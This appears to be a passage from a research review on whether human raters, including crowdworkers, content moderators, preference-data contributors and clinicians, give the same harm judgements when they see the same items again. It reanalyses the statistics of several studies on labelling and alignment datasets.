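|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
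| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The figure for offence is almost identical to the 74.5% in the bilingual study, but that does not make 75% a constant of human labelling. The researchers chose items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so a typical collection, with its many easy items, should produce steadier labels. The kappa for offence was also much lower than in the bilingual study, at 0.27, probably because raters used one label much more than the other.

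The results didn't support Abercrombie and colleagues' assumption that questions about offence and sentiment would be more subjective than questions about grammar and logic. Two of the tasks offered three labels, which makes agreement harder, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the instability in harm labels may have nothing to do with morality, since people also change their minds about whether one sentence follows from another.

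The study's main proposal is a grid that uses both kinds of agreement to diagnose an item:

| | Raters agree with one another | Raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their own answers** | Straightforward item | Subjective item, on which people hold different but stable views |
| **Raters change their own answers** | Systematic error, or values that shifted between rounds | Ambiguous or difficult item, or careless labelling |

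Under this scheme, 38% of the offence items were straightforward, 30% ambiguous, 18% subjective and 14% in the "systematic error" category. Each category calls for a different remedy. A developer could clarify an ambiguous item or give it more context, but this would not help with a subjective item, because the raters already understand it and still disagree.

Abercrombie and colleagues expected the "systematic error" cell to be nearly empty, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose each rater has some fixed probability of calling an item offensive, and that each answer is independent of the last. Then, on average,

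within-person agreement − between-person agreement = 2 × variance of that probability across raters

A variance can't be negative, so people should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with others. Real exceptions require a change that affects most raters between rounds, such as the #MeToo movement, the researchers' example. Luck is a more likely explanation for the 14%, because each item's within-person score rests on only 16 pairs of answers and so has a standard error of about 11 points. The figure also depends heavily on where the line between "high" and "low" agreement falls on each axis.

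*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) appears to be an exception. Two people scored texts for subjectivity, then rescored 250 of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either person's second scores correlated with their own first ones. But the researchers had chosen many of the 250 texts because the two people's first scores were far apart. This selected for unusually noisy first scores, so the two people's scores were bound to agree more in the second round.

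By the same formula, little of the disagreement about offence came from settled differences of opinion. Two raters disagreed on 31.7% of the offence items, and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier answers on 25.6%, so raters' own inconsistency accounts for about four-fifths of the disagreement between them. In the bilingual study, it accounts for about seven-tenths. For the controversial kidney pair in the previous section, by contrast, most of the disagreement was between people with fairly steady views.

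It is still unclear whether the grid's labels are right. The test failed to support them, but the two researchers who sorted its items rarely agreed beyond chance (kappa was 0.26 for the offence items and 0.02 for the reference task). With sorting this unreliable, the test would probably have failed even if the grid were sound. A better test would change the items, for example by adding context to half of the supposedly ambiguous ones and checking whether raters then stop changing their answers.

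### Chatbot replies, four months apart

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), raters did a task much closer to AI safety testing. They read conversations between people and a chatbot, then answered 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, and misinformation and political references, marking the last reply as safe, unsafe or unsure on each. They also judged whether the conversation made sense. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 40 sets of answers for each of 990 conversations and repeated the whole exercise four months later.

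Each round had 96 raters, but only 19 people took part in both. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least 10 times, and one did so 3,199 times.

The paper doesn't say how many answers each person gave twice, so those counts don't show how often people changed their answers. If the rater with 3,199 contradictions judged all 990 conversations in both rounds, they gave 24,750 pairs of answers and changed 13% of them. But the average rater judged about 412 conversations per round. If this person judged the same 412 both times, the rate was 31%. If the researchers assigned 412 at random each time, about 172 would have overlapped, and the rate would be 74%. Someone with 10 contradictions could have been almost perfectly consistent.

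Even 13% would be high for this task. Aroyo and colleagues' figures on disagreement between raters imply that two raters differed on only about 7% of the safety questions, presumably because most replies were plainly safe in most of the 24 ways. So at least one rater was really unstable. That rater's 3,199 changed answers could reflect far fewer changes of mind, since someone who decides in the second round that "political references" covers any mention of a government could contradict hundreds of their earlier answers.

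Aroyo and colleagues suspect that extraneous factors influenced the raters. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, a survey of research on labelling toxic comments, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) say instead that when the same rater gives a different answer after a long enough time, the change reflects an evolving understanding and belief system. But the study they cite tracked how hateful comments on online platforms changed over time, which is not evidence about individual raters. If beliefs were steadily evolving, the bilingual raters who waited eight weeks should also have changed more labels than those who waited two, but there was no sign that they did. The 19 raters' gap of four months was longer, though, and the published counts aren't enough to determine which explanation fits them better.

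### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

All these raters had some instructions, but labelling instructions come in two very different kinds. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls them descriptive and prescriptive. Raters give their own view under descriptive instructions, much as they would in a survey, while under prescriptive instructions they apply someone else's written policy, whatever they think of it. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labelling.

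Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third also decided whether each post met the criteria, but had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Two raters agree | Kappa |
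|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed policy | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A short definition was no better than none, which matters for interpreting the bilingual study because its raters had a short definition.

Röttger and colleagues didn't ask anyone twice, so their experiment doesn't directly test whether a policy makes the same person more consistent, but the formula above gives an indirect estimate. If people agree with themselves at least as often as with others, the policy group, asked again under the same conditions, should have repeated at least about 94% of their labels. The own-view group could have repeated anything from 74% to 100%. If they were as changeable as the bilingual raters, the policy would have made them roughly 20 points more consistent. This estimate is the best available reason to think that detailed policies steady individual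 raters, and it fits the high consistency in ConvAbuse. It assumes that raters still remember the guidelines and apply them in the same way some weeks later.

Training may help annotators apply the rules consistently. For *HateDay* (2024), a collection of tweets in several languages, annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7, before starting the real work. But passing a test at the start doesn't guarantee that someone will still apply the rules the same way thousands of tweets later. Röttger and colleagues also point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that raters fall back on their own judgement when the rules don't settle a case. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that few projects ask raters to record which rule they relied on. Without that record, it is usually impossible to tell whether a label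 changed because the rater read the post differently or because they read the policy differently.

A policy can make labels more consistent without making people's harm judgements more stable, because it changes the question they are answering. A rule that any use of a certain slur counts as hate speech will produce steady labels even from someone who can't decide whether a particular use did any harm. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) contains a hint of this. In that study, people labelled 400 tweets with and without specific criteria. The labels made without criteria agreed more with one another than with the labels made using criteria. If the criteria had only made people more careful in applying their own views, the two sets should have agreed more closely.

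### Moderators at work

Professional moderators have detailed policies and daily practice, which should make their judgements more consistent than crowdworkers'. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, though, they often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift.

Outsiders can see whether a platform treats similar posts alike, but not usually who made each decision. In *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election*, Bradshaw, Grossman and McCain (2023) followed 1,035 posts that repeated 78 misleading claims. Staff at Facebook and Twitter had received reports of all of them. Each platform treated about 70% of the claims consistently, either adding a warning label to every post that made the claim or adding none. One exception was enough to put a claim in the other 30%,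 which can make the platforms look more inconsistent than they were. Twitter, for instance, labelled just one of 136 posts about an alleged scheme to backdate ballots. Bradshaw and colleagues found plausible reasons for the difference in about a third of the inconsistent cases, and different moderators may have made the decisions in the rest.

Appeals are no better as a source of repeat decisions. *BAN-PL* (2023) describes how five moderators on the Polish site Wykop vote on each reported item, with any appeal going to moderators who weren't involved the first time. This is a sensible safeguard for users, but the appeal can't show whether the original moderators would have voted the same way again. A platform could easily test this by returning old cases, unannounced, to the same moderator's queue.

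*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a 2026 study of writing style, used hidden repeats of this kind on a much smaller scale. Two annotators judged, among other things, whether sentences were annoying. They kept their label on 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items (76% and 84%). One of them called 5.6% of recent sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which looks more like a change of standard between sessions than gradual tiredness. If a moderator's threshold for "harmful" moved in the same way, the number of posts removed could nearly double from one day to the next without any change in the posts or the policy.

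Fatigue may also show up as repeated labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches and found that they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the annotators, long runs became common in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. The researchers call this autopilot, which is plausible, but a batch that contained more items of one kind would also produce longer runs.

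The layout of the labelling screen also affects how people label. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a screen for labelling hateful and offensive tweets, and the share of tweets in each category varied with the version. The order of the answer buttons may be one reason, but the researchers hadn't yet tested order or fatigue separately. A retest should therefore keep the same screen, or some of the changed labels will be due to the design.

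Another problem is that moderators see the same kinds of material again and again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites interviews suggesting that they become emotionally desensitised with exposure, though this doesn't necessarily mean they let more through. The evidence that repetition alters beliefs is better. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, asked 199 moderators to rate how interesting some news headlines were and later to judge whether the headlines in a longer list were accurate. The moderators rated as true 48.5% of the headlines they had already seen and 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment, moderators who judged accuracy from the start did not come to believe false headlines more after seeing them again.

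Lin and colleagues measured belief rather than harm, but they cite earlier work that found a similar effect of repetition for moral transgressions. If familiarity also makes a hateful post seem milder, a rater's first reading could change their second answer, so asking the same question twice isn't a neutral way to measure stability. Researchers can check for this by counting the label changes in each direction. Familiarity would reduce the overall share of "hateful" labels, while random noise that is equally strong in both rounds should change about as many labels in each direction and leave that share about the same.

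## Self-contradiction in the data used to align AI models

Content labellers usually give a one-word verdict on a post. People who supply training data for chatbots more often score a reply on a scale or choose the better of two replies, and they rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two public datasets for accidental repeats, where one person had scored the same or nearly the same item more than once.

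The first dataset, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). About 1,400 people from around the world chatted with 21 AI models and scored the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participants.

The second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), measures harm directly. It asked 100 people in the United States to imagine that a chatbot had answered a request helpfully and accurately, and to score the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the top. Everyone scored the same 150 requests, once each.

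Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how close two prompts were in meaning. They called a similar pair inconsistent if the same person's scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 19.9% of similar pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). Neither figure measures how often people change their minds about the same item, though the reasons differ between the two datasets.

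### Forty-four contradictions in PRISM

Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had exactly the same message, reply and AI model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by the type of content, the quality of the reply, how the scores differed, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
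|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (the rater has no opinion to report) | 25 (57%) | A stock reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference (the rater forms a view on the spot) | 14 (32%) | A suggestion to drop the subject of slavery, scored 90 and 59 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact (the rater misreads the reply or the task) | 4 (9%) | A reply that just repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
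| Genuine but unsettled attitude | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The category depended heavily on the content. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges went into the non-attitude group, as did seven of the eight factual ones. None of the other 18 cases did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories capture something real, but they had used content to decide the category. Two or three scores also can't show whether someone who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 has no opinion about greetings or has a firm opinion and scored carelessly.

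They also chose the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, and they don't report how many identical repeats got similar scores. As they acknowledge, the percentages in the table therefore describe only the contradictions they found and can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical, political or moral content, so the sorting provides very little evidence about harm judgements.

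### Two occasions or one screen?

These cases are evidence of instability over time only if time passed between the two scores. In many of them it probably didn't, because Kirk and colleagues' task could show a person the same reply twice on one screen. A person's opening message got up to four replies, each from a different model. Each later message got two, both from the model whose opening reply the person had scored highest. The model produced these two with some randomness, but short replies would sometimes have come out identical. One version of the dataset gives each reply its own row and repeats the user's message beside it, so a search for repeated message, reply and model would also pick up identical replies from a single screen.

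Ghafouri and colleagues don't mention removing such duplicates, and several of their examples look like them. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for its "very helpful advice" and it replies with a sentence about investing. In another, the user says someone is "confused and befuddled". It is hard to believe that anyone typed the same remark in two separate conversations and got the same reply from the same model. The users' messages were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, which would be surprising if people had retyped them. The neutral answer about Kanye West, scored 87 and 54, may also have appeared twice on one screen.

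The reply to "Hello", however, has three scores. No screen showed more than two replies from one model, so the rater must have scored it on at least two screens. The scores were still probably only minutes apart, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

One possible reason people scored identical replies differently is that the slider started in the middle. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at 50 from people who hadn't moved it. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, including the "Hello" case, include a score of exactly 50. A person who saw two identical replies could easily have scored one and ignored the other.

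A reply's score can also depend on the other replies on the screen. An average reply may look better beside three bad ones than beside three good ones, so a person can score it differently on two screens without changing their standards. This would distort a reward model trained on the raw scores. It would matter less for one trained on which reply scored higher, because shifting all the scores on a screen together leaves their order unchanged.

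Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, nearly three times the overall rate. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they count 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and find 54.9% of them inconsistent, but they don't explain the difference. Four replies on an opening screen form six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could contain up to 48,066 pairs of different replies to the same message. If the larger pool consists mainly of these, most of its "inconsistencies" are people scoring one reply higher because they thought it was better.

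### One request in two wordings

PluriHarms avoids the problem of twins but can't measure stability over time, because nobody scored the same request twice. It can show whether people score similar requests alike, though the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests.

In four of the seven pairs of requests, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one request to seem more harmful than the other. In one pair, for example, one request asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. Across these four pairs, there were 106 cases where a rater scored the supposedly worse request more than 15 points higher. So in at least 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores (44%), raters noticed a difference the researchers expected them to notice.

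The fairer test is the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Running a nuclear reactor with its safety systems defeated | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

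Across the three, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. The largest gap came from a rater who gave 100 to a reactor request presented as overriding a safety control and 0 to the same task presented as getting more power.

The averages for the reactor requests are 15 points apart, so raters as a group thought the second was less harmful. Li and colleagues had an AI model write eleven versions of each of several thousand prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept no more than two from each set. If the two reactor requests came from the same set, the model wrote them to differ in harm, and at least some raters noticed the difference.

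The app requests are better evidence of instability. Their average scores are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart. The difference in wording may have pushed raters in different directions, or their scores may have varied that much even with identical wording. Only repeating the exact same request could show which explanation is right. These requests were also rated near the middle of the harm scale, while the question about bank executives, which almost everyone considered harmless, produced few large gaps. The kidney experiments found the same contrast between closely balanced cases and easy ones.

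Ghafouri and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with 15 people and two pairs of requests. Wording made a statistically significant difference for one pair but not for the other, so the survey adds little evidence.

PluriHarms also contains evidence that people's scores aren't arbitrary. Li and colleagues showed the AI model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. The predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when the model saw the average scores of all raters instead. A person's own scores on some requests therefore helped predict their scores on others, at least within a session of about an hour. Part of the improvement may come from some people scoring everything more harshly than others do.

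### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score and found that less consistent raters judged requests less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. If people with unstable judgements really are more permissive, their errors won't cancel out, and collecting more labels from them will make a dataset more permissive but not more accurate.

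The inconsistency score doesn't use repeated items, however. The researchers had three AI models sort the requests into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores

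and averaged the ratios across themes. They treat a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

If the themes are equally large and don't overlap, a little algebra shows what this measures:

average ratio ≈ 1 − share of the rater's variance that lies between themes

The ratio is low when the theme alone predicts a person's scores. Someone who gives every self-harm request 90 and every privacy request 30 gets a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent. Someone who answers at random gets about 1, but so does someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within each theme and treats the themes alike. Li and colleagues varied how harmful the requests on a topic were, so a careful rater's scores should vary a good deal within a theme.

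Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratios, and the results support this reading. About 51% of the variance not explained by raters' characteristics was between themes, and only 11% was between raters. The ratio therefore depends much more on which requests a theme contains than on who scores them.

Scoring nearly everything near 100 does not by itself make strict raters look consistent. Their scores vary little within a theme, but they also vary little overall, so the numerator and denominator of the ratio both shrink. A rater whose scores vary randomly between 90 and 100 would still get a ratio of about 1. But the ceiling can have a subtler effect, which an invented example with five requests about weapons and five about office life shows.

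| Rater | Weapons requests | Office requests | Average score | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 0.56 |
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60 | 0.06 |

The ratios here use the variance of all ten scores as the baseline. The strict rater looks about nine times as consistent because the scale's ceiling has removed all the variation among the weapons requests, even though both raters might give the same scores a month later. A very lenient rater who gave every office request 0 would also look more consistent, because of the scale's floor. The net effect in PluriHarms depends on where people's scores cluster, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report testing this.

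Real carelessness could also produce the correlation without any difference in values. If a request deserves a score of 95, a slip can raise it by at most 5 points but can lower it by up to 95. Careless raters would therefore look lenient on harmful requests and strict on harmless ones. Permissive raters would score both low, so researchers could tell the two groups apart by comparing their scores on harmless requests. Li and colleagues had raters score three plainly harmless requests as a quality check, and those scores could be used for a first comparison.

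The claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests also seems to be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority view on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Panels from the more consistent half of raters, the group that filtering would keep, disagreed with panels from the whole group on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Panels from the less consistent half disagreed on another 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from.

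The effect on the average is also smaller than reported. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6. Removing a random half of the raters would also have flipped some verdicts, especially since Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't say how many. In these data, people whose scores closely follow the theme tend to give higher scores. We still don't know whether people who contradict themselves are more lenient, and finding out would require having them rate the same items more than once.

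### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* deliberately retested ten people after three days. They compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply used personal information about them. They could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same, and they couldn't see their earlier choices during the retest.

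| First answer | Same reply preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some of the other 24 repeat answers may have been ties rather than reversals. Ties also lower the score expected from guessing. In the main study, people called 18% of pairs "about the same", and someone who did that but otherwise chose at random would pick the original reply again only 41% of the time. Even the slight preferences probably contained some information.

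The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 11 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences and built their reward model on 291 strong ones, out of 821 usable judgements. This probably removed some noise, but about a quarter of the strong preferences had also changed after three days.

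These comparisons were about whether personal details improved an answer, so they may be a poor guide to how often people change their minds about harm. Most people would probably choose a refusal over working instructions for a weapon every time, but they may be much less consistent when choosing between two cautious answers to a question about drugs.

Measuring how often raters contradict themselves wouldn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling task would add $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably with the repeat in a different session. The different session matters most, because a rater can get through 20 short items in a few minutes and may still remember the first answer. Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual rater. If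 a rater would truly give the same answer 75% of the time, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Across a few hundred raters, though, the same repeats would give a good estimate of the overall rate and show which kinds of request raters most often answer differently the second time.

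## Clinicians who rate the same case twice

Clinicians often have to judge harm, such as how badly a wrong dose could have hurt someone, whether a death was preventable, or how long a patient with chest pain can safely wait. Researchers have sometimes asked them to judge the same case again weeks or years later, which people who rate chatbot replies are rarely asked to do. Some of the clinicians' judgements can also eventually be compared with whether the patient got better.

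Research on repeat judgements is scarcer than one might expect. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of test-retest reliability in professional judgement and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". The studies clustered in four areas: medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, human resources, and business.

### Same clinician, same patient?

Medical researchers use "test-retest" for two study designs. In one, the same clinician judges the same material twice. In the other, a second clinician reassesses the same patient, as in the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnoses. Low reliability in the second design could mean that the clinicians disagree, that either of them is inconsistent, or that the patient has changed.

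*Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage* uses the second design. Two triage nurses saw each patient, and they chose the same urgency level only 53% of the time (a kappa of 0.30). Agreement was no better when they knew the patient's vital signs (49%). We can't tell from this how often either nurse would have changed their own answer.

A changed rating of violence risk may well be correct. The HCR-20, a widely used guide, has clinicians consider 20 factors. Some concern the person's history, but others concern recent symptoms and plans for the future, which treatment can improve. In *The HCR-20 as a measure of reliable and clinically significant change*, O'Shea and Dickens used ratings of 480 psychiatric inpatients, each assessed two to four times over an average of 17 months, to find out whether their risk had really changed.

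To detect real change in a patient, we need to know how much ratings vary when the patient stays the same. Suppose occasion noise gives a single rating a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a patient's score would have to move by about 5.5 points before noise became an unlikely explanation. To measure that noise, clinicians have to rate the same unchanging material twice, such as a file or a recording.

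In *Psychometric evaluation of the Work Readiness Questionnaire in schizophrenia*, ten psychiatrists watched videos of 12 patients and rated them, then did so again three to four weeks later without seeing their first ratings. They were judging readiness for work, but the same method would suit suicide risk. Suitable films already exist, since *Testing the psychometric properties of the risk-rescue rating scale* had clinicians rate the lethality of suicide attempts from five filmed role-plays and compared ratings between clinicians. None of the studies described here measured how often clinicians change their rating when they see the same suicidal patient's file or film again.

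### How bad could it have been?

Some studies have had the same clinicians rate the severity of the same harm twice. Hospital pharmacists recommend a change when they spot a problem with a prescription, and CLEO is a scale for rating how much good the change does. Moving an antidepressant from evening to morning to help a patient sleep counts as minor. Correcting an 84-year-old man's methotrexate prescription from daily to weekly counts as avoiding a death.

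Berger, van der Linde and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, gave 79 pharmacists from 56 German hospitals 20 written cases each. After 14 days, 61 of them rated the same cases again in a different order. Berger and colleagues compare their results with those of three earlier studies:

| Country | Gap between ratings | Same pharmacist twice | Different pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
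| France | one month | 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Switzerland | seven days | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Vietnam | one month | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Germany | 14 days | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All but one of these figures are intraclass correlations, which resemble ordinary correlations but can also fall when one set of ratings is harsher overall than the other. The German 0.48 is a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, and Berger and colleagues expect it to come out lower.

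Individual pharmacists were about equally consistent in all four countries, but agreement between pharmacists varied more. The choice of statistic may explain part of that variation. However, the earlier studies also used only seven to ten raters per comparison, from a handful of hospitals. Germany has no national standard for pharmacists' work on the wards, and pharmacists who work in different ways could each be consistent and still disagree.

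The four-part sum from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much each source of variation contributes. If the two Swiss coefficients are comparable, occasion noise accounts for 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 of the variation, and lasting differences between pharmacists for 0.76 − 0.63 = 0.13. Noise is therefore about two-thirds of the variation that the Swiss pharmacists didn't share, and nearly three-quarters in Vietnam. Crowdworkers judging offensive and hateful texts produced a similar split, although they had far less training than the pharmacists and no clinical details to go on.

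In each of two other studies, 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists scored the potential harm of 50 medication errors, ten of them twice. In *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, Franklin, Assunção-Costa and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier British study in Brazil. *Validity and reliability of a method* (2025) comes from the University of Bath. Both studies found that a dependable score, with a reliability of 0.8, required averaging the scores of at least three judges.

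From this we can work out roughly how reliable one judge is. If r is the reliability of a single score, the average of n judges has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Since three judges are enough and two are too few, r must be at least 0.57 and below 0.67. So between 33% and 43% of the variation in a single score comes from who gave it and when, and the rest comes from the error being scored. We can't tell from the number of judges alone how much of that 33% to 43% is occasion noise.

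Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, are more pessimistic. They asked 40 hospital staff to rate nine errors twice on the official severity scale for England and Wales, and found that the same people's ratings differed markedly between the two occasions. Nurses and pharmacy technicians also gave higher average totals (23.6 and 25.0) than doctors and pharmacists (both 19.4).

Unclear cases seem to be harder for clinicians too, at least when researchers compare different clinicians' ratings. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) had 287 nurses rate nine incidents and got an overall kappa of only 0.21. The nurses' answers varied more when the degree of harm was unclear, as with a mislabelled specimen.

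### Was it preventable?

Hospitals also review patients' records to find adverse events, meaning harm caused by care rather than illness, and to judge whether they were preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a Dutch hospital committee review the records of 50 patients who had died a second time. They used records first reviewed between 2013 and 2015 so that members would be unlikely to remember them. One specialist read each record and presented it to at least three colleagues, and the committee then decided together.

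The ratings from the two rounds matched in 82% of cases on whether there had been an adverse event (kappa 0.64), and in 15 of 23 cases (65%) on whether the event was preventable (kappa 0.32).

Klein and colleagues then separated cases that the same specialist had presented both times from those with a new presenter:

| Question | Same presenter | New presenter |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an adverse event? | kappa 0.61 | kappa 0.66 |
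| Was it preventable? | kappa 0.64 | kappa 0.03 |

For preventability with the same presenter, the reported agreement is 57% and the kappa is 0.64. These can't both be right, because kappa is never higher than raw agreement. The other figures show that the 57% is the mistake. With a new presenter, agreement was 45%, which fits 5 of 11 cases. Subtracting those from the overall total leaves 10 of 12, or 83%, which does give a kappa of 0.64.

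The committee repeated its verdict on preventability in 10 of 12 cases when the same person presented both times, and in 5 of 11 when the presenter changed. With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the presenter made no difference. If the gap is real, the presenter considerably influenced the group.

Seven of the eight changed verdicts on preventability went from "preventable" to "not preventable". Noise alone would produce a split this uneven 7% of the time. The committee may have adopted a stricter standard for calling a death preventable. Klein and colleagues blame the poor result on the lack of a clear definition of "preventable", and a committee that lacks one could easily change its standard without noticing.

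*Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* found an even larger gap between a team's agreement with itself and its agreement with other teams. A team of two experts reviewed 25 patients' records in 2007 and again a year later. In the second review they found 32 of their original 34 drug-related harms and added two new ones. The kappa between their two reviews was 0.74 for whether a patient had been harmed, and ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 for the cause, severity and preventability of the harms they found both times. Memory is unlikely to explain much of this agreement, because a year is a long time to remember details from 25 charts. Between different teams, the kappa for whether harm had occurred was only 0.24.

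Both studies suggest that answers to evaluative questions aren't necessarily less stable than answers to factual ones. Calling a harm preventable depends on a standard for what staff should have done, while finding the harm is closer to establishing a fact. But the two experts repeated both kinds of judgement about equally well, and so did the Dutch committee when the presenter was the same. The committee's judgements diverged when the presenter changed. Steady answers to an evaluative question may therefore reflect one person's or one team's settled standard, which others needn't accept.

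Some of the disagreement arises because judging avoidable harm means judging both whether care was poor and whether it did harm. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners (GPs) often reported avoidable harm where the study team saw poor care that had done no harm. They agreed with the team in 69.0% of 335 cases. The GPs agreed with one another far more often, in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but their kappa was only 0.12 because they nearly always answered that there had been no avoidable harm.

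### How long can this patient wait?

Triage nurses decide how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs a doctor. In *Inconsistency of Emergency Department Triage* (1998), Wuerz, Fernandes and Alarcon asked nurses and emergency medical technicians to rate the severity of five scripted patients. Of the 55 people who rated them twice, only 13 (24%) gave all five the same severity both times. In *How reliable is emergency department triage?* (1999), Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues presented five such cases twice over six weeks, and four of the 12 nurses repeated all their ratings.

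Those figures make the ratings look less stable than they are, because changing just one of the five ratings counts as a failure. If every rating has the same chance q of being repeated, the chance of repeating all five is q⁵. A result of 24% then implies a q of about 75%, and a third implies about 80%. Wuerz and colleagues also used interviews in the first round and a written survey in the second, so the new format may have caused some of the changes. Fernandes and colleagues report a within-rater agreement of 0.757 for the 12 nurses.

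In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, trainees who rated the same case twice gave it the same triage level 74% of the time, and their two ratings were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Trainees agreed with one another much less, with a kappa of 0.28 or 0.29, though this measure counts near misses as disagreements.

These rates are close to the 74.5% for crowdworkers labelling hate speech but are a better result, because the nurses chose from five levels and the crowdworkers from only two labels.

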